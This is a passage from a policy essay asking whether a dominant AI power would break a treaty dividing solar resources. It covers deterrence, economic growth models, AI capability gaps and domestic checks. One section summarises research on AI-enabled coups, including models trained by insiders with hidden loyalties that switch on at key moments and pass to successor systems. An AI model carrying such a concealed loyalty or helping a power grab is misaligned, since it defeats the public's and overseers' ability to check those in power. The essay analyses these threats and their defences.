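where p is the chance that the leader will trample it, V is what it would then lose and c is the cost of a preventive war. Suppose that V is 100 and c is 30, so that the rival attacks if p is above 30%. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the leader will get one if so, and a 40% chance that the leader would then use it to trample others. Together these make p only 10%, and the rival waits. If it saw the leader's AI rapidly improving itself and became sure of the first two, p would rise to 40% and it would attack.

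This assumes that an attack would work. If it had only an even chance of stopping the leader, p would have to exceed 60%. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the threat to a rival depends on how far behind it is, so China would be unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remained nearly as good as America's.

Governments also find AI much harder to count than missiles or planes. They could easily see rockets and solar collectors, so an early breach of a space agreement might be the first clear evidence of what the leading state intended. If that state feared a preventive attack, it would have good reason to keep the agreement until it was safe from one.

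### Nuclear threats over asteroids

Even if second strikes remain possible, they may do little to protect a space agreement. Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state could resist invasion, as well as coercion over its "truly vital interests", but few governments would count an asteroid among those interests.

Goldstein and Salib explain that the United States could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not care enough about the outcome to risk a Russian strike in return. They doubt that it could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea either. That dispute is fairly similar to one over space, since both concern resources and positions outside any state's undisputed territory. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's broadest claims there. China ignored the ruling and kept its bases, and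 no state went to war to enforce it.

Enforcing a resource treaty with nuclear threats is harder than deterring conquest. An invader has to take something the defender already holds, and a defender that is losing its country has little left to protect by holding back. A state that wants its fifth of the asteroid belt has never held that share and has to make the leading state give it up. It would also have to start the nuclear exchange, and it would lose its cities over unmined metal.

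However, states might not reserve nuclear weapons for threats to their survival. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that in simulations with AI models, nuclear first use tended to come when a state was about to lose a regional war, well before national collapse. Its author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. This is a reason not to dismiss every threat over lesser stakes as a bluff, but losing a regional war is still far worse than losing an asteroid.

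Losing most of the Sun's output could eventually threaten a state's survival, but the danger would grow gradually. In the earlier example, the leader's collectors double every year and catch only about 0.1% of the sunlight after 20 years. To stop them by threatening nuclear war, a rival would have to risk its cities over one year's growth after deciding that the previous year's wasn't worth the risk. It could instead set up a "dead hand", a system that would launch automatically if the leader broke the agreement. The leader might believe that threat, but an error in counting collectors could then set off a launch that killed millions of people.

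A leader therefore doesn't need a decisive strategic advantage to ignore a space agreement. Its rivals could keep their arsenals and independence on Earth and still lose their shares of the solar system. The realist conclusion is easier to defend for space than for conquest because it can hold even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons.

### Smaller reprisals

Rivals could also respond below the nuclear level. The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* traces this idea through later strategists. When both sides fear all-out war, each has more freedom to act on a smaller scale. The leader could take asteroids, and its rivals could damage the equipment it uses to do so. The rivals' nuclear weapons would make the leader wary of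 responding with massive force.

Launch sites are large, fixed and few, and machines in space can be attacked without killing a crew. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test. States have also struck important targets inside a nuclear power without setting off a nuclear war. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones hidden in trucks to damage bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and a state at peace would be more cautious.

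How much such attacks achieved would depend on timing. If collectors multiply by doubling, destroying a fraction f of them sets the leader back by log₂(1 / (1 − f)) doublings. Destroying 90% sets the leader back about 3.3 doublings, which is more than three years if collectors double yearly but little more than three months if they double monthly. Destroying the same fraction later causes the same delay, but after ten doublings it requires destroying about a thousand times as many collectors. Attacks on launch sites would also matter much less once machines in space could build their own replacements.

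Goldstein and Salib expect the side with stronger conventional forces to win most conflicts below the nuclear level. An AI leader would probably have the stronger forces, and it could answer an attack on its launch sites by destroying its rivals' satellites. But even without winning, the rivals could make a breach not worthwhile by doing more damage than the leader would gain from it. That might be possible if the leader had little use for more than its one-fifth share.

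They could also arrange a penalty in advance. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The parties to a space agreement could apply the same penalty to a leader that exceeded its share. This threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one because the host is much less likely to have its cities destroyed for carrying it out. But the chips would have to remain a substantial part of the leader's total, so the leader would need to keep sending more as its industry grew. It could stop whenever it felt strong enough to do without them.

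## Whether an AI lead would last

A leader that felt strong enough to stop sending chips abroad could misjudge how long its strength would last and later regret breaking its agreements. Models of economic growth suggest how a lead could widen by itself, and tests of current AI systems give some idea of how far apart developers are now.

### How a larger economy pulls away

Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 3% a year, the ratio will be the same in a century. In his Forethought post on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson argues that AGI could change this. A country can't quickly turn its output into more workers today, but with AGI and capable robots it could build them. More output would pay for more labor, which would produce more output, so growth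 would keep speeding up.

Davidson calls this the Superexponential Growth Argument and illustrates it with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is always k times its current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

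Suppose one economy starts with an output of 3 and another with 2, and k is 0.01. At first they grow at 3% and 2% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 69% |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 98% |

The equation gives infinite output a few months after year 33, so real growth would have to slow before then. The argument holds only if growth becomes very fast before it reaches any limit. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything, and he thinks doublings within weeks are plausible at the limits of technology. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

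The smaller economy in the table follows the same path as the larger one, 16.7 years later. Because this delay is constant, the ratio between the two economies rises as growth speeds up. In Davidson's own example, a country with a 50% larger economy is 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. Once economies double every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leading economy is 128 times as large as the other.

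### Trade and self-sufficiency

In this model the largest economy outgrows the others, but countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

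Davidson thinks an AI leader could come to dominate the world economy. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain in US output relative to the rest of the world would give the United States about 70% of the total. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and left it with only 8%.

The United States could also reach half of world output by trading only with its allies. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together have 50.5%, so the bloc would fall below half if any one of them left. A majority that thin would also take a long time to matter. Under the equation, if the larger side starts r times as large as the smaller and grows G-fold, it ends up 1 + G(r − 1) times as large. To reach 90% of world output, a side that starts with 60% has to grow 16-fold,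 and one that starts with 50.5% nearly 400-fold.

No country makes everything it needs, so any country that left the world market would lose output. The United States, for example, would have to learn to build the chip-printing machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that an end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60% of the world's output would keep that share, but its output would have to double about 1.6 times to recover. That would take 19 months at one doubling a year, or about seven weeks at one a month. He thinks a government might accept that loss, leave the world market gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get trade terms under which it could still outgrow everyone else.

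The assumption that everyone loses equally favors the leader. If its output fell to a third of its earlier level while the others' fell only to two thirds, its share would drop from 60% to 43%, and the others would together produce more than the leader.

### Copying the leader

Davidson takes technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others, more seriously than the other objections. The leading country has to discover each new technology, but followers can buy the product, take it apart and read what the inventors published. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology.

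AI spreads in the same way. Davidson thinks that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it, because the announcement included a graph of how performance improved with the computing power the model used to answer. A company that sells access to a model also gives rivals answers they can use to train their own models.

Ordinary trade could spread the technology even if nobody tried to copy it. Suppose the United States leads in AGI. Its companies have plenty of mental labor to sell, but most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. An American company might earn the most by having its AI teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots, and any robots they built, would then be in Germany. Washington could ban such sales, but American companies would lose a great deal of revenue, and their customers might turn to Chinese AI.

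Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to block diffusion. He doubts the United States is currently united enough to do this. He thinks a small group that had seized power might do it, using obedient AI to run the government and stop unwelcome trades. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, and says China could lead a similar bloc. He is least certain about this part of his argument.

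If he is right, the other parties to a space agreement would get some warning, because a government that wanted to stay far ahead would probably have to stop its companies from selling their best technology everywhere. If it began to forbid profitable sales to most of the world, it would be harder to trust, though it might only be worried about terrorists or war.

One reader replied to Davidson that copying would be too slow to help rivals catch up. If engineers need six months to understand the leader's product, and the leader's technology is advancing a hundred times faster than normal, they will finish with a design that is in effect 50 years out of date. The reader also expected leaks to fall sharply once AI systems replaced the people who hold secrets. Foreign spies would have no engineers to recruit, and the leader could keep its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could a whole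 industry of people.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion and that companies revealed more by selling and publishing. He also asked why copying would not speed up as much as invention. The reader had pictured unassisted people trying to copy a superintelligence's work, while Davidson assumed that the followers would also have powerful AI, perhaps bought from the leader.

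Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Davidson expected AI progress to slow down eventually, after which the followers would have equally good AI. If robots and factories still had years of rapid growth ahead then, the followers could catch up. The reader expected the leader to have more than half of the world's useful machinery by that point. Davidson conceded that a leader could outgrow the world in that case, but he was less confident that machinery would multiply so quickly.

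A company could control what it sells more easily than a country could, so diffusion would be less of a problem for it, but it would start from a much smaller base. Davidson imagines a company that owns $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before others match its AI, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion of machinery. If the company's machinery doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion by the end of the nine months. Davidson originally thought such fast growth unlikely because he expected machinery to double about once a year just after AGI. He later judged it more plausible, since the company might by then have AI far beyond AGI, but he still thinks it unlikely.

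### The RAND model

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the RAND Corporation, combines copying and self-reinforcing growth in one model. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens by itself faster than the follower can close it. His model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. Some runs also track a gap in other capital, such as buildings and machines.

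If x is the gap in AI quality and z is the gap in use, x changes each year by

φ + λx + βz.

The term φ is the leader's initial head start, which fades. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it widely. The sign of λ determines whether the quality gap would shrink or grow if nothing else affected it. When λ is negative, the follower catches up, for example by copying, and at −0.14 the gap halves in about five years. A positive λ means that better AI helps the leader build still better AI. At 0.50, the gap doubles in about 17 months. The gap is logarithmic, so doubling it turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one.

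A lead can also widen when λ is negative. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use improves the AI. With plentiful hardware, the gaps grow if

βρ > λλ′,

where ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages use and λ′ is the equivalent of λ for the gap in use. If λ and λ′ are both −0.2, values of β and ρ just above 0.2 are enough. When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead use its higher income to buy more of it, run more AI and learn from that. An intelligence explosion is therefore not the only route to a lasting lead in this model.

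Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn parameters and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In each combination of head start and speed of investment, 20% to 24% of runs converged, meaning the early lead tended to disappear. The leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower by year 20 in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the combination. The lowest share came with a three-month head start and slow investment, and the highest with a two-year head start and fast investment.

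In the remaining runs the gap tended to widen, but often slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on how many runs converged.

Altogether, 2,024 runs reached the hundredfold gap, and 96% of them had self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λ). In nearly all the others, the leader opened the gap by reinvesting its income in hardware.

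Sytsma then tested responses by the follower that began once the leader was five times as rich. The toughest, a strong form of what he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and limits how fast it can expand its infrastructure. It averted the hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the cases without self-reinforcing progress, although there were only about 80 of these. With self-reinforcing progress, it averted the gap in 11.5% of cases and delayed it by an average of 1.3 years in the rest. Acting earlier raised the success rate to about 25%. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets rarely worked against self-reinforcing progress, however strongly the follower applied it.

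The model doesn't show how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such controls on a leader that might no longer need foreign suppliers.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of draws were positive (0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625). Given the ranges he chose for the other parameters, any positive λ tends to widen the lead. His range for λ therefore favored the leader from the start in more than half of the runs. No evidence shows that a positive λ is that likely, so it would be a mistake to read these results as a 39% to 62% chance that an AI leader will become a hundred times as rich as its rival.

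By a rough calculation, if about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had a positive λ, as the range implies, then about 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. Someone who accepted everything else in the model would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time if they thought self-reinforcing progress was 10% likely, and about 70% of the time if they thought it was 90% likely.

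The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on Sytsma's assumption that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in developing software would remain as a lasting gap after rivals had copied what they could. If only a twentieth remained, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.1. Davidson and his critic disagree about how much would remain, so a model that takes that fraction as an input can't settle their argument.

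The simulations are useful for showing which assumptions matter most, though Sytsma says they are not forecasts. The sign of λ matters far more than whether the leader starts three months or two years ahead.

He also cautions that a leader with a decisive economic advantage might be unable to coerce anyone, and that later shocks or policies could reverse its lead. Nuclear-armed rivals could still resist conquest, as North Korea can even though the American economy is about a thousand times the size of its own. To break a space agreement, the leader would mainly need the industry to build and launch machines, but it would need a lasting lead to be sure that its rivals would never build their own.

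### Gaps between developers in 2026

Measurements of today's gaps mostly compare models' test scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag was longer for some skills, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed it as six to seven months on cyber tasks.

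Many of the best open models are Chinese, so these estimates also bear on the gap between China and the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

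The gap between American and Chinese models may now be widening. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that it could reach nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. American developers were also making it harder to train new models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation.

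Other reports put the two countries almost level. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, put it at around 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Yet on the index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, which is 28% lower.

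Percentages like these depend heavily on the test. Suppose one model answers 65 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 47. Adding 100 easy questions that both models get right raises the scores to 165 and 147 and shrinks the gap from 28% to 11%, although neither model has changed. The sources also disagree about which country has been ahead. Stanford says the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas an American model has topped Epoch AI's index throughout.

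A lag in months is easier to interpret but also depends on definitions. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) points out that companies release models at intervals. If a Chinese model released in June scores between American models from January and April, it is either two or five months behind, depending on which is used for comparison. A model may also be further from the current frontier than its lag suggests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

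Leads between companies can be much shorter than those between countries. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, Google took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI 16 days later. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best system for its own research could be much further ahead than they show.

### What the lag would mean if progress sped up

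Copying already shortens the measured lag considerably. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. They can learn from American models' answers, adopt methods that others have already shown to work, read researchers' blog posts and obtain American chips. Spying also helps them, but much of the rest is done openly.

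These figures give Davidson's argument some support. Diffusion roughly halves the gap, but governments and companies can slow it. The restrictions reported in November might add a few months to China's lag, which is far from stopping diffusion. But they are much milder than the effort Davidson thinks a country would need to outgrow the world.

The faster AI advances, the further behind a given lag leaves a follower. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, arrived in September 2024. Models of the older type have improved by only 6 points a year. A follower seven months behind would therefore trail by about 8 points at the faster pace and 3.5 at the slower one. If progress became ten times as fast, the same follower would be nearly six years behind, measured at today's pace.

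But the lag might not stay at seven months. If it exists mainly because research takes effort, and AI speeds up the follower's research as much as the leader's, a tenfold speed-up would cut it to about three weeks. If it exists because people need time to study a rival's product or build a data centre, it could stay at seven months while the gap in capability grew tenfold. The lag could also lengthen if the leader stopped releasing models for others to learn from, or if research came to depend more on computing power than on ideas that people can share. Today's figures can't show which of these would happen, because developers still release models often and people still direct much of the research.

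How quickly solar collectors double could decide whether anyone could respond to a breach of the five-power agreement. Suppose the leader starts building collectors seven months before its rivals and everyone then builds at the same rate. If collectors double every year, the leader has about one and a half times as many as a rival that started with the same number. The rivals could still compete for the sunlight, or threaten to take more than their shares if the leader did. If collectors double every month, the leader has 128 times as many, and the rivals would have little to threaten it with.

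## Whether the dominant power would act as one

A leading state with 128 times as many collectors as its rivals would have little to fear from them, but it would still need people at home to authorise, build and guard the machines. The realist models leave those people out and treat the state as a unitary actor, with one will and one set of aims. In these models, the state therefore breaks an agreement as soon as it would benefit from doing so.

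### Why realists treat a state as one actor

Realists treat the state as a single actor, though they know that governments contain rival parties and departments. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz defends this simplification by arguing that competition pushes very different governments into similar conduct. A state caught up in internal disputes while its neighbour arms will suffer for it, and other states will copy whoever does better. Such disputes may not matter much for a theory of why great powers balance against each other.

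The argument that outside danger forces a state's factions to act together works less well for a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Its factions could argue about the asteroid belt for two years without risking an invasion.

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to compare the unitary model with two alternatives. In his organisational model, governments act through large organisations that follow routines. Soviet crews built their missile sites in Cuba in the standard layout and without camouflage, which made them easy for American analysts to recognise. A government acting as one and seeking secrecy would hardly have built them that way. In his model of bureaucratic politics, policy results from bargaining among officials whose views depend partly on the departments they run, and it may be something none of them wanted.

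Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose most of these officials and can overrule them on anything they care about. If he was right, officials could quietly obstruct a small breach of a space agreement but would have much less influence over a decision to seize most of the Sun's output, which any president would follow closely.

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game, in which governments bargain both with each other and with the groups at home whose approval they need. The win-set is Putnam's term for all the deals those groups would accept. If they reject a deal their government meant to keep, he calls this involuntary defection. In 2003, for example, the Turkish government asked parliament to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey. The motion fell three votes short, and the United States invaded from the south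 instead.

Putnam was explaining how states make deals, but a government may also need approval at home to break one. Suppose the dominant power in a five-power agreement wants nine tenths of the asteroid belt, and the other four do nothing. Its lawyers will defend taking up to half, and its allies will supply parts only while it takes no more than four tenths. If it needs both groups, it stops at four tenths. If it learns to make the parts itself, it can take half, and if it also replaces the lawyers, it can take all nine tenths.

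### Who could refuse

A large breach of the five-power agreement would need help from several groups, each of which could refuse at a different point.

| Group | What the breach needs from it | How it could refuse | Why the refusal might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive officials | Orders, legal opinions, licences | Object, delay, leak or resign | The president can replace them |
| Legislature | Money, and perhaps a new law | Deny funds or ban the project | Machines that build more machines need little money after the first launch |
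| Courts | No ruling against the project | Declare the licences unlawful | Judges may find that nobody has a right to sue |
| Armed forces | Protection for the machines | Disobey orders | Guarding an empty asteroid is not obviously a crime |
| AI developers | Systems to plan and run the work | Limit permitted uses by contract, or train models to refuse | A competitor may accept the work |
| Space firms | Rockets and spacecraft | Decline to launch | They stand to profit |
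| Allies | Parts, ground stations, diplomatic support | Withhold them | The leader may learn to do without |

Legislatures have a good record of checking the executive, since Congress used its control of funding to limit missile defence tests during the dispute over the ABM Treaty. American courts are a weaker check, because they apply a newer statute when it conflicts with an older treaty, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own.

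Space firms have shown that they can at least threaten to refuse. In June 2025, after President Trump suggested cancelling Elon Musk's government contracts, Musk said that SpaceX would immediately begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX also needed the government, and Musk withdrew the threat within hours.

If a breach needed all seven groups to go along, and each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all would agree would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The real chances would not be independent, because a president whose party controlled the legislature and had appointed most of the judges might win over three groups at once. AI could also reduce the number of groups needed. If machines took over the work of soldiers, AI developers and space firms, four groups would remain, and the chance would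 rise to about 41%.

Most of these groups would also have to act early. Once machines in space can repair and multiply themselves, a legislature that cuts off the project's funding or a firm that stops launching rockets may have little effect. The groups are less likely to act if the government has reinterpreted the treaty, because its lawyers will tell them the project is legal.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

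A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tested what happens when an AI developer refuses its own government. Anthropic was one of four companies that signed contracts of up to $200 million each with the department in July 2025. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic said it had asked for two exceptions. It did not consider current AI reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it regarded mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of their rights.

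On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March under two different laws. Anthropic challenged both designations. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a federal judge in California struck one down in August as "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

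The appeals court's reasons bear on whether a developer can restrain a government. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains what evidence the court relied on. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it refused to answer, and the company had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable even if Anthropic had no hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates.

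A developer can therefore refuse through its contract, its training of the model, and its control of later updates. Under this ruling, the government may treat that ability as a reason to exclude the developer. Commanders understandably want tools that work when they need them, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how an army fights. But a government that buys only AI systems that never refuse an order loses a possible check on unlawful orders.

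The dispute was still open in November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former national security officials. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their complaint that the Pentagon reached its conclusion first and justified it later. They also pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, as one would expect from Allison's account of divided governments. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably grant one because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since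 2018.

Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do. By 1 May the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. One developer's refusal may delay a government that has other suppliers, but the leading developers would probably have to refuse together to stop it.

### Staff who want a slower race

Employees have also tried to influence their companies and government. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, had 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier". They asked only for the ability to slow down, although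 ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the statement as a call to do so.

Washington has since acted on AI safety without providing that ability. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October President Trump put Clayton in charge of a new AI task force. On 3 December members of the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Those steps could reveal a dangerous model but would not slow the whole industry.

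Some company leaders now want to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He says Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who think this falls short, have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei had also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI had made the same commitment. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

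These disagreements make it hard to say that the United States has a single policy on AI, let alone a single will. They are weaker evidence that anyone in the country could stop it from breaching a treaty. Signing a statement is much easier than refusing to work, and the employees appealed to the government because they did not think any company could safely slow down alone.

American disunity could also limit an American lead, since competing companies would spread technology that the government wanted to keep at home. Davidson adds in his post for Forethought that cutting other democracies off from trade would make everyone poorer, including Americans, and would offend many people who value freedom and justice. Taking other democracies' shares of the solar system would probably meet less opposition at home than cutting off trade. The same people might object, but it would cost American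 consumers nothing, and companies would profit from the new resources.

### How AI could make a state more united

Every ruler so far has needed other people's cooperation. In March 1920, the leaders of the Kapp Putsch took over government buildings in Berlin. Civil servants would not work for them, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and that coup failed too.

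In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end this dependence. The paper identifies three ways AI could help a small group seize power, and each would also make it easier for a leader to break an agreement that much of the country wanted to keep. Davidson also discusses the paper with Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were openly loyal to them personally and followed their orders rather than the law. These systems would then carry out an order to take the other powers' sunlight without involving anyone who might object. After firing a reluctant minister, the leader would no longer face a ministry full of staff who sympathized with that minister.

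Loyalties could also be secret. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve the public in normal use but favor one person when it mattered. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the armed forces might adopt one of these models without knowing about the loyalty. Legislators and judges would believe they still had a check on the executive until they tried to use it. The Pentagon's concern about Anthropic's influence over Claude is similar, although the court did not find that Anthropic had any secret plan.

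A few people might also have sole access to the most capable AI. They could use it to develop weapons, plan strategy and break into computer systems, as if they had a huge expert staff that never leaked or resigned. Everyone else, including the courts and the opposition, would have weaker tools.

Coups have usually depended on expectations as well as force. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) describes soldiers in a coup as trying to join whichever side they think will win, which is why plotters rush to capture broadcasting stations. AI soldiers that were already loyal would not need persuading. With such soldiers, the unitary model would describe a state better than it ever has, and the only internal check on the leader would be the leader's own judgement.

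Using AI in government need not lead to any of this. AI systems that obeyed the law rather than any particular official could be a more reliable check than people, who can be frightened or bribed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems, including for those who oversee the government. States could apply the same approach to space by building machines that would not operate beyond an agreed share. To count as a foreclosure guarantee, that restriction would have to be very hard for a later government to remove. The other four powers would also need to inspect it, and the leading power would probably hesitate to show them how its best systems worked.

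### A company as the leader

The leader might be a company, which is usually more united than a country. Davidson imagines a company that first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research and then buying most of the world's AI computing power. It would then have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined before its competitors catch up. Even $1 trillion of purchases a year would not be enough, so the company's machines would have to build more machines.

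In Davidson's earlier example, the company's $1 trillion of physical capital doubles every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion, against about $400 trillion for the rest of the world. The company comes out ahead only if each doubling takes no more than about 32 days. After the same nine months, it would have roughly $90 trillion if each doubling took six weeks, and $1.7 trillion if each took a year. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world builds nothing in the meantime.

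Davidson considers this outcome plausible but unlikely. The company would need a strong monopoly, very fast self-replicating machines and a government that did not intervene. The government would have strong reason to intervene, because so much industry could quickly produce weapons. Davidson suggests that the company could lobby, fight in court and make officials dependent on its services, but it would have to keep this up as its growth became more alarming.

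Employees could also resist. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff were supporting their boss against the board, but their threat showed how much the company depended on them. A company whose AI did nearly all the research would depend much less on its staff.

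A company could threaten a space agreement long before it outgrew the rest of the world, because it would need only enough industry to launch machines that could copy themselves. It would also never have agreed to the Outer Space Treaty, since only states are parties. If the company had become stronger than the home state responsible for it, other powers would have a valid complaint against a government that could not do anything about it.

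### When one part breaks what the rest would keep

Internal divisions can cause a state to break a treaty as well as prevent it from doing so. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the treaty rights of 51 Mexicans on death row and had to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that he could not compel it, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. The United States would have kept its obligation if the president had had the power to bind Texas.

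Private firms can break space rules too. In January 2018 the start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after American regulators had refused permission out of concern that the satellites would be too small to track. The regulators collected a $900,000 penalty, but only after the satellites were in orbit. A penalty of that size would hardly matter to a company that could start a self-multiplying belt of solar collectors with one launch.

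When one firm breaks an agreement, competition can push others to break it too. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow weaker safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Similarly, a space firm that would have respected a limit on solar collectors may abandon it when a competitor does, even if the government and most of the industry wanted everyone to comply.

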